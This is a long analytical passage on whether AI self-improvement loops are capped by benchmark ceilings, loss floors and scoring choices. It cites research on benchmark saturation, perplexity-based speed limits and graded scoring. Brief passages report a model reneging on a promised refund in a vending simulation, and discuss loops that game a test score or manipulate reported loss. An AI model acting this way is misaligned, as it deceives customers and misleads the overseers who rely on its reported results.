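The same company's programmers had shown a similar pattern before they used AI tools, with a corresponding factor of 0.86 across 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022. People usually make the large changes first and polish afterwards, so the number of changed lines can fall even without a fixed set of reachable edits. That number does not measure quality either, since a programmer can fix a serious fault by changing one line.

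Neither dataset tests the hypothesis about growing reach, because neither isolates the effect of an agent rewriting its own scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would test it. The experiment would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, they would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share is the same for all four, the richer scaffolds have not extended the agent's reach.

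*RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which AI research agents try to improve a smaller model, provides some evidence that scaffolds matter. When the agents could change only the scaffold and not the model's weights, the model's score rose by 0.167 on a software-engineering benchmark and by 0.120 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. These gains are large, but they could mean either that the model solved tasks it could never solve before or that it more reliably solved tasks it could already solve.

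Running more agents in parallel may not help much. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best of several agents' answers cannot beat the best answer any one of them can reach. It can still raise a benchmark average. If two agents each solve a different half of the tasks, picking the right answer each time would solve all of them. But in their experiment, the failures overlapped heavily. They counted five runs of each of the six set-ups as 30 agents, and a majority of the 30 failed the same 23 of the 55 problems.

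### Removing the maximum by changing the scale

Any percentage below 100 can be put on a scale without a maximum. If p is the share of tasks solved, the log-odds are

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Tasks solved out of 500 | Percentage | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 0 |
| 450 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 495 | 99% | 4.60 |
| 499 | 99.8% | 6.21 |
| 500 | 100% | Infinite |

Converting scores to log-odds removes the bound on total gain, because log-odds can rise without limit. But the test is no more informative, since it still has only 501 possible results and the highest imperfect score is still 499 out of 500. Log-odds also leave the order of the results unchanged, so a loop that always keeps the higher scorer makes the same choices as it would with raw scores.

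Counting results makes the ceiling argument work on any scale. For example, a system that starts with 350 of 500 tasks solved can set a new best score at most 150 times.

In practice, scores stop reliably showing improvement sooner, because they also depend on chance. Suppose one agent fails one task in 1,000 and another fails one in 10,000. On 500 randomly chosen tasks, the first gets a perfect score 61% of the time and the second 95% of the time. They tie more than half the time, even though the first agent fails ten times as often.

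Using log-odds does change the behaviour of a loop that uses the size of a gain. On the percentage scale, going from 50% to 60% counts ten times as much as going from 98% to 99%. In log-odds, the first gain is 0.41 and the second is 0.70. A designer who cares about rare failures might prefer log-odds, but would need many more than 500 tasks to measure the difference between 98% and 99% well.

Some logarithmic scales keep a maximum. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, measure capability by how far a model's loss, or error, has fallen from a reference level. They also assume a lowest possible loss for each task:

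capability = ln( reference loss / current loss )

averaged over tasks. If the reference loss is four times the lowest possible loss, capability cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. Their framework asks when capability could grow to infinity in finite time, but on this scale it cannot, unless the assumed floor is too high.

### Limits that may come first

A fixed maximum score may never limit a system that stalls well below it. In *RSIGym*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 96.75% of the available improvement on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, but only 18.41% on Terminal-Bench and 19.89% on SkillsBench. None of the six research agents achieved more than a quarter of the available improvement on either of those two benchmarks, so something other than the maximum held them back there.

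More money did not reliably remove that obstacle. With twice the budget on Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 0.06 lower.

The model itself can limit self-improvement. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, Sonnet and Haiku worked on the same problems with the same scaffold. A problem counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the problems and Haiku 44% to 49%, depending on the feedback. Haiku had ample room to improve, but three further rounds did not bring it close to Sonnet's level.

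*RSIAgent* (2026) shows a self-improvement loop that still makes gains when its score is well below the ceiling. The system explores an unfamiliar computer environment and stores what it learns without changing the models' weights. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the share of tasks it completed rose from 37.8% to 42.7%, which is less than a tenth of the possible improvement.

Growing difficulty can end self-amplification on a scale that has no maximum at all. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability x by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. His model then compares two quantities:

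R = g / σ

Here g is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones over successive development cycles, while below 1 their effects fade.

Burtsev supposes that each research paradigm has an effective limit X and that difficulty rises as σ = β / (X − x). With his reference values β = 2 and X = 1, and an invented g of 5, R falls as follows:

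| Capability x | Difficulty σ | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 |

Self-amplification ends at a capability of 0.6, well before the limit, although ordinary progress continues. If a new paradigm then moved X to 2, R at the same capability would jump to 3.5. The limit is an assumption of the model, so the calculation shows what would happen under a finite paradigm but doesn't establish that AI research has such a limit.

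Physical resources can also run out. Jafari and colleagues derive limits from a facility's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth. These limits apply even when the objective has no ceiling.

### Replacing tests as they fill up

Self-improvement may not require a single objective without a ceiling. Evaluators can instead give a system progressively harder tests, as schools do with students. If the maximum score is 1 and the system starts each new test at 0.40, it can gain up to 0.60 on each test, so the total possible gain grows without limit as tests are added. In self-play, stronger opponents take the place of harder tests.

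*RSI-Env* (2026) offers some support for bounded tests. It compares self-improving agents that receive benchmark feedback with agents that receive only a goal in words, either to improve in general or at one kind of task.

| Score after self-improvement | General goal | Goal for that kind of task | Benchmark feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, solved in at least one of three attempts | 9.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
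| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 77.2% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

Benchmark feedback did best on two of the three benchmarks. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap between 60.0% and 56.7% is one problem. The goals stated in words are open-ended only in that they are vague, and the comparison does not test an objective without a maximum. The results also show why it helps to use many tests at once. The agent told to improve its knowledge did best on SimpleQA, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%.

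Limited tests have a theoretical advantage too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate, a program that must accept or reject each proposed change, can always reach a verdict, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Given a task the present agent fails, the proof constructs a replacement that runs the gate on itself, then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong.

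The problem disappears if the designers limit how long each test runs and how many changes the system may propose. A program can then try every proposal and find an improvement if there is one. These are limits on testing, not on the score, since "success" in the proof is always either 0 or 1. The guarantee covers only what the limited test measures. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which every step raises the test score but lowers the true score.

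One objection to the exam analogy is that somebody has to keep writing new exams. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and those written by experts lasted longer. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

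The figure of 29 depends on how much noise one allows for. Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index from the gap between the best and fifth-best models:

saturation = exp( −(gap / standard error)² )

To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the saturation index uses a standard error calculated as if a test of n tasks had only √n tasks. For a 500-task benchmark on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. If the formula used all 500 tasks, the index would be 0.17, which counts as low. Across the 60 benchmarks, switching between √n and n left the ranking much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

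Saturation differs from stagnation, in which the leading models tie well below the maximum score. A stagnant test can become useful again when a new kind of model breaks the tie, so replacing every test that stops separating models would discard some too early.

A test can also need replacing long before any system scores 100%. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other physical systems, warns that a held-out set loses its validity if a loop repeatedly uses it to choose among candidates, because the loop begins to favour versions that happen to suit the tasks in that set.

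At present, people do much of this work. Chen and colleagues conclude that a loop cannot sustain itself because nobody can reliably verify judgments about what to work on and what counts as better. If people keep supplying new tests, they and the loop together can have an open-ended objective, even though each test has a maximum score. A system meant to run without people would have to find its own new tests.

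### Whether every fixed purpose saturates

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) argues much more broadly that performance levels off under any fixed purpose, even with unlimited computing power, so an open-ended system must be able to create new purposes.

In their model, a purpose determines which signals count as data. P(E) is the best performance that the system can achieve from experience E. They make two assumptions:

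- More experience never lowers P.
- P has an upper bound.

A sequence that never falls and has an upper bound must converge, so performance levels off. The upper bound comes from the second assumption, and the proof does not show that every purpose has one. Hegelich and colleagues point out that the assumption holds when the available data are finite.

Zhu and Van Roy's endless switches are a counterexample to the broad claim. The agent's only goal is to maximize reward, which can grow without limit. In the version with bounded reward, both assumptions hold and performance levels off, but the task is still open-ended in Zhu and Van Roy's sense.

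A system can also level off far below its ceiling if it keeps collecting more of the same data when other data would let it improve further. Hegelich and colleagues state that any growing stream of experience brings the system within a chosen distance of the ceiling after finitely many steps, but their two assumptions do not guarantee this.

As a remedy, they propose adopting a new purpose whenever the present one is nearly exhausted. The new purpose must admit signals that no earlier one did. They recognise that the supply of new purposes can also run out. If every purpose combines three basic ones using "and", "or" and "not", the basic purposes divide all signals into at most eight regions, so a system that starts with one region can expand at most seven times. They therefore let the system extend the language in which it states its purposes, and rely on Gödel's result to ensure that every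 extension leaves something undecided.

A second theorem shows that a fixed, closed system cannot keep producing information that is new in a strict sense. A program and a step number are enough to reconstruct everything the program has done up to that step. If the program is a million bits long, describing its first n steps takes about 1,000,000 + 2 log₂ n bits. A history that gained one new bit per step would need a longer description than that after slightly over a million steps, so the program cannot produce it.

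This result also depends on its assumptions. Hegelich and colleagues require information that no program could derive from the system's past, and they accept that a short program can generate endless complexity of other kinds. Coin flips would supply such information at a steady rate without improving the system. The theorem applies only to closed systems, so it does not limit a coding agent that receives new problem reports from users.

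Their own design has one fixed, built-in purpose, which is to construct new purposes whenever the existing ones saturate. They place no upper bound on how often the system can do this, so their argument for saturation does not apply to that purpose.

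## Measured quantities with no known best value

A self-improving system can be scored on a measured quantity, such as how fast a program runs or how much a shop earns. These scores have no preset maximum, unlike test scores, where the test's designers set the maximum when they choose how many questions to ask. Physics, mathematics or the market usually limits these quantities, but people seldom know what the limits are.

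| Quantity | What the evaluator measures | What limits it | Does anyone know the best value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Seconds to finish a fixed job | The hardware and the least work the job needs | Rarely |
| Cost | Money or energy spent on a fixed job | Prices, and a minimum energy for erasing each bit | Physicists know the energy minimum, but real chips use far more |
| Profit | Money at the end of a period | What customers will pay | No, though the designers of a simulation can estimate it |
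| Size of a mathematical construction | For example, the number of multiplications in a method | A bound that mathematicians can sometimes prove | Often only to within a range |
| Prediction loss | How badly a model predicts text it has not seen | The unpredictability of the text itself | No |

Some problems have no fastest program. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for certain artificial problems, given any program, there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Measured cost can improve while the system stays the same, because it falls when a supplier cuts its prices.

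### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a general-purpose loop for improving quantities like these. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more numbers. The loop then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier ones, plus a few others as inspiration.
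2. Gemini, Google's family of language models, reads these programs and their scores and proposes an edit to the parent.
3. The evaluation function runs the edited program. Cheap tests can come first, so that poor candidates fail early.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, which keeps a varied set of programs as well as the top scorers.

One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The school method uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve worked on a program that searches for such methods, and the score depended on how few multiplications the search could reach. It found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Later in 2025, Dumas,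 Pernet and Sedoglavic published a method with 48 that doesn't need complex numbers.

Mathematicians have proved that every method of this kind needs at least 34 multiplications. The record can therefore be broken at most 14 more times, and nobody knows how many of those improvements are possible.

One kernel, or low-level routine, used to train Gemini cuts large matrices into tiles to multiply them. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses the tile size. The evaluator timed the kernel on half of a collection of matrix shapes from real use, and the other half served as a held-out test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

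These two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel could save no more than about 5%. AlphaEvolve achieved a form of self-improvement by speeding up the training of the models it runs on, but the measured quantity, the kernel's speed, improved far more than the speed of training as a whole.

### Money as a score

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. The second version lasts a simulated year, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

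Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both companies have since released stronger models. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000. This estimate is based on assumptions about how well a competent player could negotiate and choose products, so it is not a maximum, but it shows that the 2026 result was still far from the limit.

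### Prediction loss and its hidden floor

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The expected loss is called the cross-entropy, and it has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + excess error of the model

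H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's. The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The excess error D(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

perplexity = e^(cross-entropy)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

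Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence the next word is "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. A model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%.

| | Calculation | Value | As perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's cross-entropy | −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 | 0.592 | 1.81 |
| Entropy | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| Excess error | 0.592 − 0.500 | 0.092 | |

Training can remove the 0.092 but not the 0.500, which is the floor. Anyone can calculate the floor in this example because the true probabilities are given. With real text, researchers observe only a total such as 0.592 and can't tell how much of it a better model could remove. The floor is still above zero, but its value is unknown.

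Researchers can estimate the floor by training many models and extrapolating. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 with the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of the model's parameters, D is now the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. They estimated E at 1.69 per token. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they had recovered from one of the original charts, and got 1.82. Either number applies only to one kind of model and one collection of text, and a better design might go lower.

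The floor also assumes text free of contamination, since a model can predict a file it has memorised with almost no loss.

Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on 1,000 bytes of text is 225 nats. With 250 tokens the loss per token is 0.90 nats, but with 200 longer tokens it is 1.125 nats, although the model has predicted the text equally well. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.225 nats, or about 0.32 bits, per byte in both cases.

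### Contests in faster training

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, measures how quickly entrants can train a language model to a fixed loss. The model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trains on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28. The first time was 45 minutes. A year later the record was under three minutes, and entrants have set dozens more records since.

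The records have not come at a steady pace. The third introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights that made training much faster. As late as the 58th record, an entry introduced a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text. A slow stretch in such a contest is therefore poor evidence that the limit is near.

The speedrun is useful as a test for AI research agents because time is easy to measure and hard to dispute. However, many of the winning ideas are public, so an agent may recall them from its training data. The record list also omits failed attempts, and a trick that helps a tiny model may not help a large one.

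In Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an agent edits a training program, trains a small model for a fixed five minutes and measures the loss in bits per byte. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the old version. It can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

Karpathy left an agent running for about two days. It tried about 700 changes in five-minute training runs and found around 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This transfer matters more than the loss in the original runs, because five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training, and an edit that needs an hour to help would look like a failure.

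Other programmers soon adapted the method to ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant of it to Liquid, the company's language for web page templates. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the resulting code processed templates 53% faster and made 61% fewer memory allocations.

Neither training contest lets entrants change the training data, which is a large source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At the largest scale they tested, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were small, but the results suggest that a loop restricted to the training code is limited to the smaller source of progress.

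### OpenAI's loss curve

Leading AI companies had long kept their models' losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for 13 of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Prediction and compression are equivalent because a token to which a model assigns probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to store. In the "yes" and "no" example, each word takes an average of 0.85 bits to store using the model and would take 0.72 using a perfect one.

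OpenAI measured its models' loss on a held-out part of its own source code, before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

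Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

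It isn't clear what caused the change. One possible cause is AI's own contribution to research, but gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the line is steep because the company was catching up, and the steepness may not last.

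The measurement could also be at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though its author doubts this. The commentary also notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came well before 2026, so it could distort the early part of the curve but would not explain the later bend.

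Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as evidence that pretraining can still improve, and the recent points support him. But a reader who saw only the points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have found almost no progress in nearly three years and might have concluded that the floor was close.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. The acceleration coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

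In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with the loss curve bending sharply while two broad capability indexes stayed on their trends. METR researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, so it would miss such differences.

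### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki also wanted AI companies to use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they advance AI before their safety methods catch up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

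Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

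His first objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
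|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

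Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to those models, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

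Kaplan's second objection is that a company could cheat while giving up almost nothing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) explains that changes to the training method could worsen the reported loss without weakening the model. In a self-improvement loop, the incentive is the opposite, to make the loss look lower than it should. If companies used the loss as both a target for their research and a limit on it, they would need to guard against manipulation in both directions.

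The third objection is that capping pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection rules out using perplexity as the only limit, but it is weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which included other measurements. Kaplan's alternative would add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Comparing companies would be difficult under either plan because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

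### Gains that the number misses

A language model's loss depends on the probability it gives each correct token, regardless of the token's importance. If a model predicting the text of medical notes raises its probability for the correct digit in a dose from 37% to nearly 100%, its total loss falls by about 1. Reducing the loss on each of a hundred commas by 0.01 lowers the total by the same amount, but a doctor would care only about the improvement on the dose.

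Profit is also an incomplete measure of how well a business is run. In one Vending-Bench run, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. The money stayed in the account and counted towards the score. A real business might lose that customer, and an honest owner would not want to keep the money.

A faster program isn't necessarily more useful. Tests can check that its output is still correct, but runtime doesn't measure whether the new code is too intricate for anyone to maintain. The program's task may also not be worth doing. If nobody reads a company's monthly report, a self-improving system could cut the time to generate it from an hour to a second, setting a record at every step, without helping anyone.

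## Turning an open quantity into a score

A self-improvement loop that works on several tasks has to put their results on a common scale, and that scale can have a ceiling even when the measured quantity doesn't. Suppose the task is to speed up a program. The baseline takes 100 seconds, and the reference, written by an expert, takes 50. One agent cuts the time to 25 seconds and another to 12.5.

| Score | Agent at 25 s | Agent at 12.5 s | Highest possible score |
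|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear in speed | 3 | 7 | None |
| Log-ratio | 2 | 3 | None |
| Log-ratio, clipped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The pass/fail score is 1 for any program at least as fast as the reference and 0 otherwise. The capped score gives slower programs partial credit but still stops at 1. The other three give credit beyond the reference. The agent at 25 seconds runs at four times the baseline's speed and the reference at twice, so

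linear score = (4 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 3

log-ratio = log 4 / log 2 = 2

If another agent halved the time again, to 6.25 seconds, the linear score would rise from 7 to 15 and the log-ratio from 3 to 4, while the clipped score would stay at 3.

The linear score has no ceiling only because it measures speed. If it measured seconds saved, the two agents would score 1.5 and 1.75, and no program could reach 2, because it would have to finish in zero seconds.

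A loop that always keeps the fastest program for a single task makes the same choices on any scale that rises with speed. The scale matters once the loop averages scores over several tasks. Take two tasks with the same baseline and reference as above. Agent X gets one program down to 12.5 seconds and leaves the other at 100, while agent Y gets both down to 25. On the linear scale, X averages 3.5 and Y averages 3, so the loop keeps X, but on the log-ratio scale X averages 1.5 and Y averages 2, so the loop keeps Y.

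### What a pass mark discards

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. They argue that much of what looks like saturation comes from the scoring rather than the tasks. Most agent benchmarks score each run only as pass or fail, which can be too coarse to separate similar agents and gives no credit for beating the reference.

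To measure the damage, they counted the statistically distinct groups, or tiers, among each benchmark's top ten agents. A new tier begins at the first agent down the ranking that is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The test limits the chance of any false split to about 5%.

The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 percentage points and three tiers in September 2024. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. The largest gap between adjacent ranks was 1.4 points, but the test needs a gap of about 6.3 points to detect a difference 80% of the time. Some tasks remained unsolved, as the ten agents together solved only 91% of them.

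Errors in the benchmark's own tests were larger than those gaps. For the median agent, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that had originally passed. Correcting the results shrank the top tier among the best 30 agents from 23 to five, so better tests help to identify the leading group, but they did not settle the order within it. The correction reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

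A separate problem is that some scores give no credit for beating the reference. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for good solutions to hard optimization problems. Nearly half the runs beat the median human contestant. Dong and colleagues found that the top ten models formed one tier when they used the median contestant's result as a pass mark, but the same runs produced three tiers when they gave credit for beating it.

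| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with capped score | Tiers with credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: optimization contests | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune: faster numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency: faster real software | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench: machine-learning contests | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

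The extra credit did not help on every benchmark. Credit above the reference mainly helps when many runs have already passed it. On SWE-fficiency, which covered only seven models, partial credit below the reference separated the models best. That benchmark's official score is continuous, but it produced a single tier because failed tasks dominate its harmonic mean. On MLE-bench, pass/fail already separated the leaders, and a few extreme contest results blurred the finer score. On METR's tasks, very few runs beat the human reference, and the published results stop at that level anyway.

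Some benchmarks measure a useful quantity but leave it out of the score. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to speed up a database query, and the test times the query but reports only whether the time meets a threshold. Dong and colleagues changed 13 such tests to print the measurement and ran four models on them. Three of the models tied on pass/fail scores. On a task about investment portfolios, all runs by those three passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. With three attempts per task, the experiment gives better evidence about single tasks than about the models' overall ranking.

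Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 80 tasks sampled from three other benchmarks do. Most tasks in benchmarks like these check for a particular end result, so they can't produce a graded score unless someone rewrites them around a measurement.

### Why a harder pass mark does not solve the problem

When every model passes, the usual response is to raise the passing score. Dong and colleagues could try this on ALE-Bench while keeping the tasks fixed, because they could compare each run's contest score with any threshold they chose. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

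| Score | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Bar at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six bars per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Log-ratio, clipped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A single pass threshold separates agents only within one range of ability. Raising the threshold moves that range up, so a threshold that separates the newest models barely separates older ones from each other. Using several thresholds per task works better, and adding more and more of them approaches a continuous score.

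The evidence comes mostly from one benchmark, and 63 of the later models have reconstructed release dates. The same pattern was weak on AlgoTune and absent on MLE-bench. A real new version of a benchmark would also add new tasks, which the experiment did not simulate.

### Why the score uses a logarithm, and why it has a clip

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit, so it can use only the ratio x between the result and the baseline. Credit should also add up. If one edit makes a program three times as fast and the next doubles its speed, their credits should sum to the credit for making it six times as fast:

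f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions with this property are f(x) = k log x. Setting k to 1 / log(reference / baseline) gives the reference a score of 1 and produces the log-ratio.

The second requirement is a judgment about value. Cutting the program's running time from 100 seconds to 50 saves the user 50 seconds, while cutting it from 12.5 to 6.25 saves about six. The log-ratio gives both improvements the same credit. That suits a designer who wants to reward proportional gains equally, but not one who cares about total time saved.

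When tasks differ in scale, a few of them can dominate a linear score. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score.

Even the log-ratio can let one task dominate if the reference barely beats the baseline. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast. An agent that doubled its speed would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693. Dong and colleagues calculate that this task alone would make up a third of the benchmark's unclipped score. They therefore limit each task to 3, so that in an average over n tasks no task can contribute more than 3/n. The complete formula is

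score = gate × min(3, max(0, log-ratio))

The gate is 1 if the result passes the validity checks and 0 otherwise, so a fast program with wrong output earns nothing.

Clipping at 3 is a convention. The clip affected 4% of ALE-Bench runs, and the rank correlation with human contest ratings stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 whether the clip was at 2, at 3 or absent. In a self-improvement loop, however, the clip sets a maximum score. The agent at 12.5 seconds has already reached it, so a faster program would not score higher.

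Dong and colleagues treat frequent clipping as a sign that the reference is too weak and needs replacing. To keep scores comparable after a replacement, they date each baseline and reference and freeze both for that version. They tested comparability across versions by treating the easier half of ALE-Bench as an old benchmark and the harder half as its successor. Running three agents on both halves linked the two scales almost as accurately as rerunning every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points.

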